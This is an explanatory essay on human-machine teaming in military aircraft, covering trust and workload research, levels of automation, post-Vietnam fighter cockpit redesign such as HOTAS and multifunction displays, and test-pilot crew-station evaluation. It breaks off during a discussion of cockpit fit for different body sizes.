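# Human-machine teaming in military aircraft: what cockpit design and flight testing teach about AI teammates

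## What trust, workload and human-systems integration mean in a cockpit

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine divide a task and each adjusts to what the other does. In military aviation, the person is usually a pilot. The machine may be an autopilot, a system that pulls the aircraft away from the ground or, since 2026, an uncrewed jet that flies nearby and follows the pilot's commands. Psychologists and engineers have studied such pairings since the Second World War, and much of their vocabulary comes from work on far simpler equipment, such as levers, dials and early autopilots.

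### 460 errors and what followed from them

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at Wright Field in Ohio, analysed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. They worked from interviews and written reports, as The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts. A companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers another 270 errors in reading and interpreting instruments. Investigators asked pilots to describe an error in detail, then sorted the answers by type.

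About half of the 460 were substitution errors, in which the pilot meant to move one control and moved another. Inconsistent cockpit layouts explain much of this. From left to right, the engine levers on the B-25 bomber were throttle, propeller, mixture. On the C-47 transport they were propeller, throttle, mixture, and on the C-82 they were mixture, throttle, propeller. A pilot who changed aircraft kept the habit of the old order. Other pilots confused the landing-gear lever with the flap lever, which on some types was close by and felt much the same.

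Accident investigators called all this "pilot error". Fitts and Jones thought the label hid a mismatch between how people assumed the work should go and how pilots actually did it. If so, more training and sterner warnings would fix little, while redesigning a lever might fix a lot. Alphonse Chapanis, another wartime psychologist, had already pressed for knobs that pilots could identify by touch, and The Mobility Forum notes that conventional aeroplanes still have them.

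The study covers only the errors that pilots remembered and chose to report. It has no record of how often they moved the same levers correctly, so it can identify kinds of error but not error rates. The categories have still held up fairly well. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) used adapted versions of the original questions to ask people about flying, driving and using computers. The categories of control error carried over across these activities better than the categories of instrument-reading error did.

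Fitts had come to Wright Field in July 1945, with Walter Grether, to form the psychology branch of the Aero Medical Laboratory. The laboratory grew into the Air Force's Human Engineering Division and continues within the Air Force Research Laboratory. In a chapter that the Air Force reissued as a technical report, Fitts treated the human as one link in a control system, and displays, controls and human error as parts of a single design problem. On this view, whoever specifies and buys the aircraft has to address that problem well before a pilot sits in it, and has to consider the mechanic who must reach the parts and the instructor who must teach the procedures.

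Human-systems integration (HSI) is the part of engineering and procurement that fits a system to the people who operate, maintain and train on it. The US Army set up an HSI programme called MANPRINT in the 1980s, and the Department of Defense later wrote HSI into its acquisition rules.

### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental and physical capacity that a task takes up. A pilot can have a high workload with both hands still, for instance while working out which of four radar contacts is dangerous. Two tasks that are easy alone can exceed the pilot's capacity when done together. Test crews can't measure workload directly, so they estimate it, mostly with rating scales.

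Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around the aircraft, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley set out the standard model, which treats these as three levels. A pilot may see a contact on the display (perception), recognise a hostile fighter turning in (comprehension) and expect it to be within missile range in a minute (projection). A failure at an early level usually leads to errors at the later ones.

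Reducing workload often, but not always, raises situation awareness, because it leaves the pilot with attention to spare. A pilot who holds altitude by hand knows the altitude as a by-product of holding it. When the autopilot takes over that task, the pilot has to check the altitude deliberately.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure could cause harm. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a task to the machine. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research in fields from organisational studies to neurology, gives the standard account of how the two connect. It defines trust slightly differently, as an attitude: the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance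 when complexity and unexpected situations make it impractical to understand the automation fully. They also argue that people respond to technology socially, so trust influences their reliance on it much as it would with a colleague.

Trust influences how much a pilot relies on automation but doesn't determine it. A pilot may distrust the autopilot but switch it on because they need to read a map, or trust it completely but fly by hand for practice. So a trust questionnaire and a log of autopilot use measure different things, and their results can differ.

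A pilot can over-trust a machine that is working correctly. On many aircraft, the autopilot's altitude hold uses air pressure to keep a constant height, which is in effect a height above sea level, not above the ground. Suppose a pilot flying low over flat country engages it and looks down to sort out a radio problem. The function has worked on every flight so far, but this time the terrain rises while the aircraft holds its altitude, so the aircraft gets closer to the ground.

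Another pilot under-trusts the altitude hold because it once dropped out in turbulence, and has refused to use it since. On a two-hour transit over the sea, where it would work well, this pilot flies by hand and so checks the fuel and radar less often. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation in a way that violates its assumptions, and disuse when people reject capabilities it has. They also warn that reliance is a matter of degree, because automation can have many modes and people may rely on some but not others.

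Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Both pilots need high trust over the sea and very little among hills, so a medium amount on every flight would not serve either of them better. Lee and See call this matching of trust to the situation "specificity". They distinguish it from "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability.

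They also name three things trust can be based on: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The low-level pilot had excellent evidence about performance but had neglected process and purpose. A track record only covers conditions that have already come up, which is one reason designers care about transparency, the degree to which a system shows its state, its reasons and what it will do next.

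### How much the machine does, and of what

An altitude hold does one job when the pilot tells it to. Other systems advise, or wait for consent, or act and report afterwards. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set these arrangements out on a ten-step scale, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it its best-known form in 2000:

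| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects that |
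| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The big change is between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 onward the action goes ahead even if the pilot does nothing. This matters in a cockpit because a pilot who does nothing is most likely busy with something else.

A single number on the scale doesn't show which tasks the machine is doing. In one fighter, the computer might find and rank threats but leave the choice of response to the pilot. In another, the pilot might find the threats while the computer chooses and launches the countermeasure. The two might well get the same average score, even though a fault in the first computer can give the pilot a false picture and a fault in the second can launch a countermeasure by mistake.

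Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. When a mistake could have serious consequences and the automation was not fully reliable, they were warier of high automation in selecting decisions than in gathering information. However, the four levels still describe a machine at only one moment, and a mission has several phases. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy to think about design, partly because they drew attention to the machine and away from how it and the person worked together. That seems right for design, though the scale is still useful for stating who has to act for something to happen.

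### What is left for the pilot

Any of these arrangements leaves the person with some work, and Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that it is usually the wrong work. In her account, designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, and they automate the parts they know how to, which tend to be regular and well understood. The operator keeps the rest, and must also now watch the machine and take over when it fails.

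Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance research for the Royal Air Force as evidence that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm helps, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. The problem is deeper when a computer has taken over a decision because it can decide faster, or from more data, than a human can. The monitor then cannot check each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

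Taking over from automation is even harder, because manual skill fades without use and the machine tends to hand back control when conditions are abnormal. The pilot then needs more skill than before but has had less practice. The pilot also needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

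Her examples came mainly from industrial process plants, and she drew on other people's studies rather than running an experiment. The paper establishes a drawback of automation that designers should look for and that a test under normal conditions is likely to miss. It doesn't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. A system can degrade pilots' skills and still prevent more pilot deaths than it causes.

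### Evidence from research on robots

Unlike most cockpit automation, robots move about and act at a distance, as does an uncrewed wingman. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled studies to find what raises or lowers trust. They gathered 29 empirical works from 1996 to 2010 and kept those that measured trust as an outcome, concerned a robot rather than a software decision aid, and gave enough data to compute an effect. Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, and eleven supplied 47 experimental effects.

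In the results below, *r* is a correlation, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Cohen's *d* is the gap between the averages of two experimental groups, measured in standard deviations. The number of studies is in brackets.

| Factor | Correlation *r* | Experimental effect *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | +0.26 (10) | +0.71 (11) |
| Robot, overall | +0.24 (8) | +0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance, e.g. reliability | +0.34 (5) | +0.71 (2) |
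| Robot's attributes, e.g. appearance | +0.03 (5) | +0.47 (8) |
| Environment, e.g. task and team | +0.11 (4) | +0.47 (5) |
| Human, e.g. experience | +0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that trust depends mainly on the robot itself, especially how well it performs. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. They acknowledge that the experimental figure for performance comes from two studies. The near-zero figure for human factors also comes from two studies, one of which found almost no effect and the other a strong negative effect of −0.88. Hancock and colleagues attribute the weak result for human factors partly to a lack of data.

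How the studies measured trust matters more for a cockpit. Nearly all of them asked participants to rate their trust once, after a single interaction. Those ratings show how much trust people report, but not how much they rely on the robot or how their trust grows or collapses over months of flying. Many of the robots were also household helpers or social companions. The finding may still hold for pilots, but someone would have to test it on them.

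Two military stories in the paper illustrate the point about calibration. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Soldiers in Iraq never used SWORD, an armed robot sent there in 2007, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Hancock and colleagues present SWORD as a case of trust that failed to develop, but it could equally be a case of good calibration, since an armed robot that moves unexpectedly deserves little trust.

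A decade later an update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, confirmed the three broad categories (human, robot and context) and identified additional factors within them. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults and care robots, the update still found robot factors stronger than human ones. But human factors now mattered too, including people's expectations of the robot's performance and their satisfaction with the interaction. The earlier near-zero result for human factors was probably due to a gap in the data, and any account of trust should include a pilot's background and expectations.

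*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) grouped studies from 2011 to 2020 by the kind of risk the person faced: a robot performing badly, a leak of private information, a loss of money or a heavy machine close by. Studies of performance were the most likely to show a rise in trust. But the differences between categories were not statistically significant, so the result supports the importance of reliability without showing that it matters more than the other factors.

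### Tool or teammate

Hancock and colleagues observed in 2011 that soldiers mostly saw robots as tools for specific jobs, and expected some robots to become team members as their abilities grew. Researchers still dispute whether "teammate" is a fair word for any machine. Three practical questions are enough for a working distinction between tools and teammates, even if that dispute remains unsettled.

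A tool and a teammate differ in who starts an action. An altitude hold engages only when the pilot switches it on, while an uncrewed aircraft with orders to search an area may turn towards a contact unprompted. They also differ in who adapts to whom. A pilot learns how a tool behaves and works around it, whereas in a team the machine also changes what it does in response to the pilot, for example by holding back a message during a hard manoeuvre. The third difference is how far the pilot can foresee the machine's behaviour. One sentence can describe everything an altitude hold will do, but not everything an agent will do. An agent is software that chooses its own actions towards a goal it has been given, whether its behaviour was learned or written by hand.

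A system can resemble a teammate in one respect and a tool in another. A recovery system that takes the controls to avoid the ground acts without being told to, like a teammate, but if it always flies the same manoeuvre, the pilot can predict it as fully as any tool. Being able to predict what a system will do probably matters most for trust. A pilot who knows the rule behind an altitude hold can work out what it will do over hills without trying it there. If nobody can state an agent's rule briefly, the pilot has to rely much more on its record and on how closely the current flight resembles the flights in that record.

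## How fighter cockpits were redesigned after Vietnam

The F-4 Phantom was the main American fighter of the Vietnam War. It was fast and powerful but awkward to operate, and in a close fight the pilot had to hunt for small switches while trying to keep sight of another aircraft. The fighters that followed, the F-15, F-16 and F/A-18, had very different cockpits. People often attribute the changes to lessons from Vietnam, and some did address problems that F-4 crews had met in combat. Others depended on new electronics or aerodynamics and would probably have come without the war.

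### The F-4 in combat

In the F-4, the pilot sat in front, flew the aircraft and fired the weapons, while a second crew member sat behind and worked the radar. In the Navy, this was a radar intercept officer, who was not a pilot. The Air Force at first used a second pilot.

In air combat the F-4's two-person crew relied mainly on two missiles. The Sparrow homed on radar energy that the F-4 bounced off the target, so the F-4 had to keep its radar on the target until the missile arrived. Firing one usually took both people. The one in the back found the target and locked the radar on to it, and the pilot steered and fired. The Sidewinder homed on heat and did not need the radar, so the pilot could fire it alone. The Air Force's F-4C and F-4D had no built-in gun, although they could carry one in a pod. The later F-4E had a gun in the nose.

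To change from Sparrow to Sidewinder in an F-4C or F-4D, the pilot moved a "radar/heat" switch that was on neither the throttle nor the stick. In *Interesting read* (2017), a discussion thread on a pilots' forum, one contributor recalls that crews routinely fitted the switch with a plastic tube so that the pilot could slap it without looking during hard manoeuvres. Another mentions pilots cutting up oil-sample tubes for the purpose. These anonymous recollections can't show how many squadrons did this, but they suggest that the unmodified switch was hard to find. According to the same thread, the older F-100 and F-105 let the pilot cycle through weapon modes with a button on the stick, so the F-4 was a step backwards in this respect.

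The pilot also looked down for airspeed, altitude, fuel and a copy of the radar picture from the back seat. The F-4B had a gunsight that reflected an aiming circle onto a small piece of glass, and the pilot still had to look back and forth between it and the instruments, according to a reader's comment on *In the cockpit with real Topgun instructor*. In that article, Dave Baranek, a former instructor at the Navy's Topgun school, reviews photographs of several generations of cockpit and credits the F-4 with a head-up display (HUD). The reader seems to be right, since a HUD shows flight and weapon data over the outside view, not only an aiming mark. Baranek also describes the view out of the F-4 as relatively poor and thinks its designers did not prioritize visibility.

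The Navy and the Air Force both reviewed their air combat results during the war. The Navy's Ault Report of 1969 examined the poor performance of its missiles and led to the founding of Topgun. Project Red Baron, the Air Force's counterpart, filled three volumes, according to the blog article *air combat over vietnam* (2017). Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, a summary from the Air Force's training command, describes problems with training and awareness. Crews with many kinds of mission seldom had the chance to master air combat, and few had any experience against the small, agile fighters they would meet. Those who lost their aircraft to an enemy fighter rarely saw it or even knew they were in a fight. The recommended remedy was realistic practice against enemy aircraft or good substitutes.

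The finding about unseen attackers bears on cockpit design, because a pilot who can't see past the seat and the canopy frame will miss some of what is behind. It also bears on training, since better lookout habits might have prevented some of the same losses. None of these findings concerns switches.

### Changing weapon in a turning fight

Suppose an F-4D pilot has a Sparrow selected while chasing a MiG. The MiG turns hard, and the range becomes too short for a Sparrow, so the pilot now wants a Sidewinder.

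1. The pilot takes the left hand off the throttle, because the right hand has to keep flying.
2. The pilot finds the radar/heat switch, by feel or with a glance down, and moves it to heat.
3. The left hand goes back to the throttle. If the pilot glanced down, they now have to find the MiG again.
4. The pilot points the nose near the MiG and listens for the tone in the headset that means the missile has detected heat.
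5. The pilot fires.

Steps 1 to 3 don't help the pilot aim, and they come at a bad moment. In a 5 g turn, the pilot's arm feels five times as heavy as normal, and a MiG that is out of sight for two seconds may not reappear where the pilot expects it.

The remedy is called HOTAS, for "hands on throttle and stick". Designers put the switches needed in combat on the two controls the pilot is already holding. In 1974, McDonnell Aircraft, which built the F-4 and F-15, tested one such layout for the Air Force in a full-size cockpit mock-up. Its throttle had a three-position weapon switch, which *High Acceleration Cockpit Controller Locations* (Mattes and Asiala, 1975) describes in detail. With this layout, the pilot makes the same change as follows.

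1. With the left hand still on the throttle, the pilot moves the weapon switch to the short-range missile.
2. The HUD changes automatically to the aiming display for that missile.
3. The pilot points the nose at the MiG, presses a button near the weapon switch to free the missile's seeker, and fires.

If the MiG comes too close even for a Sidewinder, the pilot can select the gun with the same switch. The pilot never has to let go of a control or look down into the cockpit.

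Forty pilots, nearly all of them from the Air Force, sat in the mock-up and said whether they could do each task as a test conductor read it out. Asked about selecting the short-range missile, 39 said yes and one said maybe; for the gun, 38 said yes and two said maybe. Those who said maybe complained that the G suit or a wrist pad got in the way. This is good evidence that the pilots could reach the switch and understood it, but it doesn't show how much time the switch would save, because the mock-up was stationary and nobody ran the same tasks in an F-4 layout for comparison.

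More direct evidence comes from the F-4 itself. According to a contributor to *Interesting read*, a modification to the F-4E put a three-position switch on the left throttle, where the pilot used the little finger to select radar missile, heat missile or gun. The modification moved the switch but left the aircraft and its missiles much the same, which suggests that the old position was a problem in its own right.

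McDonnell's engineers instead justified the mock-up's layout by the pilot's workload. The summary volume of *High Acceleration Cockpit Controller Locations* divided a fighter mission into 1,308 small tasks, 67 of them in air-to-air combat. Of the combat tasks, 36 needed a physical action and 31 were visual. So many tasks in so short a time would overlap unless the pilot could do them without moving hands or eyes far. This argument would apply to any busy fighter, whether or not its designers had studied Vietnam.

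### From dials to screens

HOTAS keeps a pilot's hands on the throttle and stick, and the HUD lets the pilot read airspeed without looking down. The HUD's optics make its symbols appear as far away as the outside world, so the pilot doesn't have to refocus either. Refocusing was a recognised concern, and *Advanced Integrated Fighter Cockpit Study* (Zipoy, Premselaar and Kopchick, 1971) included data on how long 35 observers, aged 21 to 55, took to shift focus from 26 inches, roughly the distance to an instrument panel, to 20 feet.

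A HUD can also show too much. Baranek recalls that most F-14 pilots had a low opinion of the one in the F-14A, which was cluttered when everything was switched on and showed very little in its simplified mode. The Navy didn't get an improved version until the F-14D.

The HUD could not hold everything, and the rest of the panel was filling up. Each new radar, radio or jammer brought its own dial and row of switches. Zipoy and colleagues, who worked at Boeing and the Air Force between 1969 and 1971, expected "a proliferation of controls and displays" to overload the pilots of the 1980s. They wrote out a complete mission, analysed what the pilot had to do in each part of it, and designed a cockpit in which a few electronic screens replaced many instruments. Such a screen, called a multifunction display, can show radar, then a map, then the state of the engines.

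The team built a single-seat mock-up with three interiors. One had a conventional centre stick, another had the flight controls mounted on the panel, and the third had a panel that wrapped around the pilot. They developed the wraparound design further by using failure records from the F-111A to work out what the pilot would do after equipment failures. They concluded that the design, if built, would meet the needs of a 1980s fighter. They based this conclusion on analysis, and pilots had yet to evaluate the mock-ups.

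A follow-up study at Boeing did involve pilots. *Analysis and Flight Simulator Evaluation of an Advanced Fighter Cockpit Configuration* (Willich and Edwards, 1975) applied the idea to the A-7D, an attack aircraft then in service. The new design replaced many single-purpose switches with one panel whose keys changed their labels. To change a radio channel, the pilot pressed a key for communications, then one for the UHF radio, then one for channel selection. The keys then became a number pad, on which the pilot typed the channel and pressed "enter". The panel therefore had four levels, and what each key did depended on the level.

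They did not put everything on this panel. Their guidelines kept dedicated switches for several kinds of function:

- emergency functions that must work when much else has failed, such as emergency flaps
- functions with a traditional place, such as ejection
- controls that belong with another control, such as the gun switch
- functions that are rarely needed but highly critical, such as the master fuel switch

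Communications, navigation, sensors and aircraft systems went on the shared panel. Weapon controls mostly kept switches of their own.

Eight pilots tested the design in a simulator. Six were serving fighter pilots and two were former Air Force pilots working as consultants, with an average of 2,575 flying hours. Each flew short air-to-air, air-to-ground and landing missions over two twelve-hour days, with and without simulated failures. Willich and Edwards recorded tracking, bombing and landing accuracy and data-entry time, then collected the pilots' opinions by questionnaire and interview.

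Seven of the eight found the panel easy to operate, but they split evenly on whether it was efficient. Those who thought it inefficient believed they could press several dedicated switches faster than they could work through four levels. Changing a radio channel took about five seconds, during which an aircraft at 450 knots covers more than a kilometre. Pilots also complained about small, dim labels, a lag before the entry appeared, and keys that gave no click or other tactile feedback.

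The experiment couldn't settle the dispute over efficiency, because no pilot flew the same missions with the old dedicated switches. It compared the panel working normally with the panel partly broken. Willich and Edwards acknowledged that even this was an easy test, because every panel failure came while the autopilot was flying and the pilots had nothing to do but fix it. They concluded that the panel was promising, but that its workload benefits existed "now only potentially".

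Designers improved the controls by giving the number pad a standard layout and making the right screen page come up automatically when the pilot chose a system. They also restored a separate switch for identifying the aircraft to controllers, a function pilots used often.

### Canopy, stick and seat

A bubble canopy rises above the fuselage so that the pilot can look to the sides and behind. Some fighters had one well before Vietnam, including late P-51 Mustangs in the Second World War and the F-86 Sabre in Korea. The designers of the F-4 and several of its contemporaries set the canopy lower to suit high speed, which made it harder to see behind. Baranek calls the F-14's large canopy one of many lessons from Vietnam. He thinks the view from the F-16 is even better, because the seat is mounted high and the canopy has no frame across the front.

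The F-16's side stick has a different origin. In most earlier fighters, the stick moved rods or cables that worked the hydraulic controls. The F-16's designers made the aircraft slightly unstable in pitch, which improved its turning performance but meant that a computer had to correct it continually. The pilot's stick therefore sends electrical signals to the computer, a system called fly-by-wire. Because the stick no longer had to move a linkage under the cockpit floor, it could be small and sit on the right-hand console, where the pilot's forearm rests during a hard turn.

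The first F-16 stick measured the force of the pilot's hand and did not move. Pilots disliked this, and the makers soon gave it a small amount of movement. Mattes and Asiala report that the pilots in the McDonnell mock-up also preferred a stick that moves to one that only senses force. A control that moves lets pilots feel how large an input they have made.

The F-16 seat leans back 30 degrees, and the reason commonly given is protection against g. In a hard turn, blood pressure at the eyes falls below the pressure at the heart by an amount that grows with the g level and with the height of the eyes above the heart. If the pressure falls far enough, the pilot's vision goes grey and then black. Leaning back reduces the height. If *L* is the distance from heart to eyes along the body and *θ* is the angle of the seat back from vertical, then

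height ≈ *L* cos *θ*

At 20 degrees the height is 0.94*L*, at 30 degrees 0.87*L* and at 65 degrees 0.42*L*. Going from 20 to 30 degrees cuts the pressure drop by only about 8 per cent, while going to 65 degrees cuts it by more than half. This calculation treats the body as a straight line, and a headrest that lifts the head forward reduces the benefit somewhat. Still, it suggests that the F-16's seat offers only a small advantage in g protection, though people sometimes claim a large one.

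The McDonnell mock-up was an attempt to get the large advantage. Its seat moved from 20 degrees in normal flight to 65 degrees in combat, and the flight controls rose with it. According to the summary volume, the reason was that new fighters could exceed what a pilot in an ordinary G suit could stand in more than a fifth of the conditions they could fly in, and in over three-quarters of those the engineers expected for air combat.

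Four pilots first compared four positions for the stick and throttle. The engineers ranked the positions on reach, visibility, task times, head movement and the pilots' preferences. Controls that sat on the side consoles and rose with the seat ranked highest. Many of the measured differences between positions were not statistically significant, so the ranking is better evidence of what the four pilots preferred than of how well they performed.

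The larger trial followed, with 20 pilots at Nellis Air Force Base and 20 at Edwards. They wore full flying kit, including helmet, mask, gloves and G suit, and worked through cruising, evading a surface-to-air missile, dropping a laser-guided bomb and fighting other aircraft. All of them thought future fighters needed better g tolerance. Only three doubted the seat was practical, mostly because they worried about ejecting from it.

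The pilots' detailed comments were less favourable. The large headrest blocked the rear view that pilots need in air combat. Many pilots found the throttles too close to the cockpit wall, with only a quarter of an inch of clearance. Pilots with shorter arms had to lean forward to reach the radio and navigation controls. With the seat reclined, the pilot's body or oxygen mask hid part of the threat display, and 14 of the 40 pilots answered "maybe" or "no" when asked whether they could monitor it.

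Mattes and Asiala expected redesign to fix most of these problems, which is plausible for reach and visibility. But the seat was designed for high g, and a pilot lying back in a stationary mock-up feels no extra g. The trial could test whether pilots accepted the idea, but centrifuges, simulators and flight tests were needed to find out whether they would fight better in the seat. No American fighter in regular service has adopted a seat that reclines this far.

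### The F-15, F-16 and F/A-18 compared

The three fighters combined these features differently. The table describes the early single-seat versions.

| | F-15A | F-16A | F/A-18A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the type | 1972 | 1974 | 1978 |
| Main air-to-air weapon switch | Throttle | Throttle | Stick |
| HUD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel | Mostly dials, with a radar screen | Mostly dials, with a radar screen low in the centre | Three multifunction displays, with a keypad below the HUD |
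| Stick | Centre, moves | Right side, barely moves | Centre, moves |
| Flight controls | Mechanical, with electronic assistance | Fly-by-wire | Fly-by-wire, with mechanical backup |
| Seat | Near upright | Leans back 30 degrees | Near upright |
| Canopy | Bubble, with a frame in front | Bubble, no frame in front | Bubble, with a frame in front |

In the F-15, one person did the air-to-air work that two had shared in the F-4. HOTAS helped, but the radar probably mattered at least as much. The radar's computer removed most of the ground clutter and showed targets as clean symbols, so the pilot no longer needed a specialist to interpret the display.

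Baranek gives several reasons besides good design why the F-16A panel looks simpler. The aircraft had one engine to monitor instead of two, its early radar had limited air-to-air functions, and the pilot relied heavily on the HUD. He makes a similar point about the F-14, whose front panel looks tidy partly because many of the controls are in the back seat. A tidy panel can therefore reflect either better design or less work for the person in that seat.

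In the basic version of the F/A-18, one pilot flew both fighter and attack missions. Zipoy and colleagues had described this problem, and the F/A-18's solution was close to theirs. It used a few screens that changed with the task.

HOTAS layouts also differed between aircraft. A pilot who moves from an F-15 to an F/A-18 finds the weapon switch under the other hand. This is a milder version of the problem Fitts and Jones found in the 1940s, when pilots who changed bombers or transports kept using the lever order of their previous aircraft.

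### How much of it came from Vietnam

| Change | What made it possible | Link to Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon switch on the throttle | Ordinary switches and wiring | Direct: the F-4E itself got one |
| Bubble canopy | Giving visibility more priority against drag | Strong: it fits the Red Baron finding on unseen attackers |
| HUD | Compact computers and display tubes | Weak: the A-7 had one before the war ended |
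| Multifunction displays | Digital computers | Weak: the design studies started from the growth of avionics |
| Side stick | Fly-by-wire | No clear link |
| Reclined seat | Airframes and engines that could sustain higher g | Indirect: the war revived interest in turning fights |

The dates also suggest that the Air Force did not simply learn from Vietnam, run studies and then build better cockpits. Zipoy and colleagues finished in 1971, when work on the F-15 was already well under way. Willich and Edwards's simulations and McDonnell's mock-up trials ended in December 1974, when the F-15 had been flying for two years and the F-16 prototype for most of a year. The weapon switch in McDonnell's mock-up resembles the one in the F-15, but the F-15 came first, so any influence would have run from the aircraft to the mock-up. The studies could more easily have influenced the F/A-18, which flew later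 and relied much more on shared screens.

Vietnam may still have influenced cockpit design in ways that left few written records. Most of the 40 pilots in the mock-up trial had flown ground-attack missions in Southeast Asia, and eight had air-to-air combat experience there. Engineers who talked to such pilots every week would have heard about the F-4's switches even if nobody mentioned them in a report.

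### A switch that does the same thing every time

Moving controls to the stick and throttle reduced how much pilots had to reach, but space there was limited, so designers gave some switches several functions. On the McDonnell stick, a button for the little finger steered the nose wheel on the ground and started an automatic radar search in the air. With the radar off or on standby, the same button disengaged the refuelling probe. Depending on the weapon mode, the throttle button that freed a missile's seeker could also release the lock on a bomb's seeker or adjust the rudder trim, the small correction that keeps an aircraft flying straight. Pilots objected to the shared trim control and wanted a dedicated one.

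Screens have a similar drawback. A dial is always in the same place, but a page on a multifunction display may be three key presses away, and the pilot has to remember which keys to press. The controls can also be small. The contributor to *Interesting read* who described the F-4's plastic tubes thought "fiddly small" fairly described everything in the F-16A cockpit.

Practice overcomes much of this. Baranek was stunned by the dozens of panels and controls when he first saw the rear cockpit of an F-14. After training and his first months with a squadron, when he flew about 39 hours a month, he found himself reaching for switches almost without thinking. He concludes that training matters however good or bad the design is. A pilot who flies much less may never develop this ability, or may lose it.

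The new cockpits did not solve the workload problem either. In 1985 specialists from NATO countries met in The Hague to consider the fighters of the next century. Their paper, *Impact of Future Developments in Electronic Technology on Cockpit Engineering* (edited by Eggleston, 1987), describes pilot workload as excessive in many military aircraft, especially single-seat ones. The specialists divided a typical air-defence attack into 42 tasks, including 16 in weapons management, 11 in flight-path control and 10 in communications and command. HOTAS makes many of these tasks quicker, but the pilot still has to remember them and do them in the right order.

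The design did make individual controls easy to trust. A weapon switch with three positions selects the same three weapons on every flight. The pilot can try it on the ground, learn it by touch and know what it will do in a fight. In Lee and See's terms, the pilot has evidence of both performance and process, because the switch behaves consistently and follows a simple rule. A button with several functions is just as consistent, but the pilot can predict what it will do only by knowing which mode the aircraft is in. If the pilot is wrong about the mode, the button will do something the pilot didn't intend, even though it is working correctly.

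The mock-up trial also touched on a machine that acts without a command. The seat reclined when the pilot pressed a switch on the stick, and nearly all the pilots accepted that. An alternative was a seat that would recline by itself at a set g level, sparing the pilot an action in the middle of a fight. Two of the 40 pilots answered "maybe" to the task of positioning the seat, which Mattes and Asiala attribute to a wish for an automatic seat. However, they concluded from the questionnaires and discussions as a whole that an automatic seat was not desirable.

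## How test crews judge a cockpit

In McDonnell's stationary mock-up, pilots said whether they could reach a switch. A crew testing a real aircraft must also find out whether the pilot can reach it at night in full kit, what the pilot neglects while doing so, and how much that harms the mission. The US Naval Test Pilot School at Patuxent River, Maryland, teaches this work as "crew-station evaluation".

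The school opened in March 1945 with a ten-week course of 37 classroom hours and nine flying hours. The course now lasts 11 months and includes more than 500 classroom hours, 100 flying hours and 25 technical reports, according to the Naval Air Systems Command's web page *USNTPS*. An undated handout from the school explains crew-station evaluation step by step. McCloy, Wenning and Stollings (1983) reprinted the handout in *Human Factors* for students at the Air Force's test pilot school. Some of the equipment it describes is long obsolete, but the method applies to any cockpit.

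### Defining the task

The crew starts by defining what the pilot has to accomplish and in what conditions. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* calls for an explicit mission and for tasks that a pilot can repeat. Each task should require enough control inputs to stress the system and last long enough for the crew to tell a brief disturbance from steady behaviour.

A series of crashes in the 1950s shows why the conditions belong in the definition. Investigators reviewing unexplained fatal jet fighter accidents noticed that the pilots were usually inexperienced and often turning at about 2,000 feet in cloud or on a black night. In 24 cases over two years, the pilot's last message before a high-speed dive was that he was changing radio channels.

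In nearly all these aircraft, the channel selector was far back on the right-hand console. To reach it, the pilot had to change hands on the stick and turn his head down and to the right, away from the flight instruments. Moving the head this way in a turning aircraft can disturb the balance organs of the inner ear and cause severe vertigo. Engineers moved the selector, and the handout reports that such accidents "virtually ceased". It gives no accident rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the explanation fits the details of the crashes well.

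According to the handout, an experienced instrument pilot, or any pilot in clear weather, would probably not have crashed. A test crew that checked only whether a pilot could change channels would have approved the cockpit.

### Checking reach and vision

Test crews next check whether people of different sizes can see and reach what they need. From 1970, specifications required Navy cockpits to fit aviators from the 3rd to the 98th percentile. An aviator at the 3rd percentile for reach has a shorter reach than 97 per cent of aviators.

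This range covers 95 per cent of aviators on any one measurement, but fewer on several at once, because a person with a long back may have short arms. The handout lists six important measurements, including eye height when seated, reach and the length from buttock to knee. If the six were unrelated, the share of aviators within the range on all of them would be

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Body measurements tend to rise together, so the true share is higher than 74 per cent but still below 95. The choice of population matters too. In 2020 the Air Force told designers of new aircraft to base their designs on the people it could recruit instead of a 1967 survey of male pilots.

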